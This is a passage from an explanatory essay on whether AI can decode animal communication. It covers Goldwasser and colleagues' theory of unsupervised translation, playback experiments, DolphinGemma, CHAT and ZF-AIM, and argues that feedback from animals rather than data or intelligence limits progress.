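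Structure of this kind isn't enough to show meaning. A waltz also has rhythm, tempo, rubato and ornaments, but they don't convey facts such as where to find food. In the honeybee's dance, separate features do give the direction and distance of food. Sharma and colleagues say that codas might work like this, or that their features might be meaningless alone, like the sounds of speech. They didn't study meaning or play codas to whales through a loudspeaker.

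### Translation without paired examples

Translation programs usually learn from the same text in two languages. Nobody has a whale text with an English version, but programs have learned to translate between English and French with little or no paired text. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask when this could work for animals. Their method goes like this:

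1. Imagine a perfect translator, such as a mermaid who is fluent in both whale and English. Nobody can consult her, but her translations define what counts as correct.
2. List the possible translators, and assume that the perfect one is among them.
3. Run all the recorded whale messages through each translator.
4. Judge how plausible the resulting English is. A language model can do this, since it rates "The calf nursed from its mother" as over 1,000 times more likely than the same sentence with "father".
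5. Keep the translator whose output is most plausible overall.

The paper illustrates this with Welsh. We know that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and sharks eat sharks. The Welsh sentences are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd siarc eog* and *bwytaodd eog bennog*. *Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, as only "sharks" does in English, so it must mean "shark". *Eog* must then mean "salmon" and *bennog* "herring".

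If the Welsh speaker never mentions sharks eating sharks, the remaining sentences are that *siarc* eats *eog* and *eog* eats *bennog*. This fits sharks, salmon and herring, but it fits salmon, herring and mysids equally well. Hearing the same two sentences more often wouldn't help the listener decide which translation is right.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this for randomly generated languages. With at least 99% probability, the share of wrong translations is at most a constant times

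log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of things English can name, r the number the animals can name, d the average number of facts about each thing, and m the number of recorded messages. The common ground, α, is 1 if both languages agree on all the facts and 0 if their facts are unrelated. Four times as many recordings halve the term with m. The other term shrinks only if the two languages share more facts or there are more facts about each thing.

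In these models, learning without paired examples may not take many more recordings than learning with them. But the bound is weaker if a whale's world has little in common with ours. Halving α doubles the part of the bound that depends on recordings and quadruples the part that doesn't. As α approaches zero, the bound no longer guarantees anything. Some messages may also have no English equivalent, and even the mermaid might be able to translate them only as "something about echolocation".

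Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that translation may be feasible if the animals' communication is complex enough. But complexity here means many facts about each thing, not many different signals, so the 143 combinations of coda features don't show that sperm whale communication is complex enough. If codas mostly tell other whales who is nearby, there are few facts to translate. The theory also doesn't account for how much computing the search for a translation would take, and the researchers tested it only on artificial languages, including one with nine things to name.

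Fluent and consistent translations would be encouraging, but they wouldn't prove that the translator was right. The paper raises the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

### Playback experiments

A translation of an animal's call therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on how sensible it sounds to us. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (Yovel and Rechavi, 2023) argues that it is very hard to work out the context of a call and that our human way of perceiving the world will always bias us. Researchers have to use controlled experiments to check any context inferred with AI.

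The usual check is a playback experiment, in which researchers play a call to animals and watch how they respond. Suppose a small bird seems to have a special call for hawks:

1. Researchers record the call from several birds when real hawks appear.
2. They hide a loudspeaker near other birds and play the call when there is no hawk.
3. At other times they play a different call from the same species, and an unrelated sound that is equally loud.
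4. Someone who doesn't know which sound was playing watches silent video and notes whether the birds look up or dive for cover.

If the birds take cover only after the hawk call, the call alone must be enough to make them hide, since there was no hawk to see. Pfungst used the same logic when he tested Clever Hans.

Recordings alone can't separate causes in this way. If sperm whales used a certain coda whenever they were between dives, which is also when they socialize, a program could wrongly label it a friendly signal. Researchers at Tel Aviv University warn in a newer study that sorting calls only by how similar they sound can mislead, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). They say that reliable decoding also takes observations of behaviour and sometimes measurements of brain activity.

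Playback has limits too. Birds that dive for cover might have understood "hawk" or "hide", and the experiment above doesn't show which. A call that means "the fishing was good yesterday" might produce no visible response. Playback could also harm the animals. Sharma and colleagues say it is necessary to establish what codas mean but could have long-term effects on an extremely vulnerable population, so researchers should understand the structure of codas first and then design precise tests.

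Other recent projects collect observations that such tests would build on. Researchers in Spain used AI to classify more than 127,000 calls of crows and their chicks, ynet reports, and found that most were quiet murmurs at close range. Other researchers studied how sperm whales called while a group helped at a birth and lifted the newborn calf to the surface to breathe. Both projects connect sounds to social situations, but neither has translated the sounds.

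### Machines that answer

Yovel and Rechavi also set out what a machine must do to pass their Doctor Dolittle challenge, named after the fictional vet who talks to animals. ScienceAlert explains that the machine must use the animal's own signals, so that the animal doesn't have to learn a new code. According to The Week's *When and how could humans talk to animals?*, it must also do this in various contexts and get a measurable response, as if the animal were communicating with its own kind.

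Producing realistic sounds doesn't meet this standard. Advanced Science News' *Could Doctor Dolittle be an AI bot?* points out that AI can already mimic animals by learning the statistics of their calls. One model trained on several thousand fruit bat calls produced a sequence no bat had ever made. Nobody could tell from the sequence alone what it would mean to a bat, if anything.

Google's *DolphinGemma* (2025) describes a model trained on dolphin recordings from the Wild Dolphin Project, which has studied Atlantic spotted dolphins for 40 years. The model predicts the next sound in a sequence, as a language model predicts the next word, and can generate new dolphin-like sounds. This may help researchers find patterns, but a model can continue a sequence correctly without any information about what the dolphins were doing.

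The same partners have a separate underwater device called CHAT, which a diver wears. Maginative's *With DolphinGemma, Google is Trying to Decode Dolphin Language Using AI* explains that it plays artificial whistles for objects such as scarves and seaweed. If a dolphin imitates a whistle, the device alerts the diver, who can respond. This could produce a small shared vocabulary, but the dolphins would be learning a human invention, so it wouldn't pass the Doctor Dolittle challenge. Pilcher similarly argues that dogs that press buttons with recorded words are, at best, using human language. Both cases are closer to training an animal than to decoding its calls.

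TechRadar's *Google’s new AI model could someday let you understand and talk* reported that Google planned to release DolphinGemma for others to use in the summer of 2025. No published playback test seems to show that dolphins respond to its sounds as they would to another dolphin's. *Can A.I. be a dolphin Doctor Dolittle?* (2026), a two-page commentary in the journal *Learning and Behavior*, still put the matter as a question.

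ZF-AIM, a model for zebra finches, has come closer to an exchange. It learned from 1.5 million calls and can trade calls with live birds in real time, according to ynet. It therefore meets the requirement to use the animal's own signals. But a bird might answer almost any finch call that came at the right moment. A stronger test would compare the birds' responses to the model, to a real partner and to real calls in random order. If they responded the same way to the model and to the random calls, the model would have learned when to call but not necessarily which call to make.

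Experts disagree about how much of animal communication can be decoded. Christian Rutz and others argued in *Science* in 2023 that decoding the communication of whales, crows and bats is coming within reach, according to University of St Andrews' *The code breakers*. Yovel and Rechavi are much more sceptical and think understanding animal language may be impossible, according to Ynetnews' *'Talking to animals as people fantasize*. Part of the disagreement is about the goal, since researchers could learn what many calls do without ever being able to hold a conversation with an animal.

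### Data, feedback or intelligence

What limits a model depends on the task, and for naming species it is mostly the supply of labelled data. General-purpose models can hardly name species, while a model trained on thousands of hours of labelled recordings does so fairly well. The right data also helps with narrower skills. When Plachouras and colleagues trained their model further on the acoustic properties of calls, its average error in estimating pitch fell from about 4,300 hertz to about 250 for species it had trained on.

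To work out what animals' signals mean, researchers mainly need feedback from the animals. More recordings of the same kind would help them find structure, but neither those recordings nor a more intelligent program would settle which of two equally plausible translations was right. The ideal learner in Goldwasser and colleagues' theory already compares every possible translator and always finds the most plausible one, so its remaining mistakes don't come from a lack of intelligence.

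Intelligence could still help in other ways. A system that knew more about whales' lives could better judge what they would plausibly say. It could also notice patterns that people miss and suggest experiments to distinguish between the best explanations. But somebody would have to run the experiments and wait for the whales. The researchers who studied political persuasion could pay tens of thousands of people to chat and then ask them what they thought. Whale researchers can't do this with whales, and collecting 8,719 codas took them 13 years.

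If progress is limited mainly by how much feedback researchers can get from the animals, they will probably understand zebra finches before they understand sperm whales, even if whales turn out to communicate more. A finch in a laboratory can hear and answer many test calls in a day. A sperm whale often leaves on long, deep dives, and each experiment could disturb a member of a clan of only a few hundred whales.
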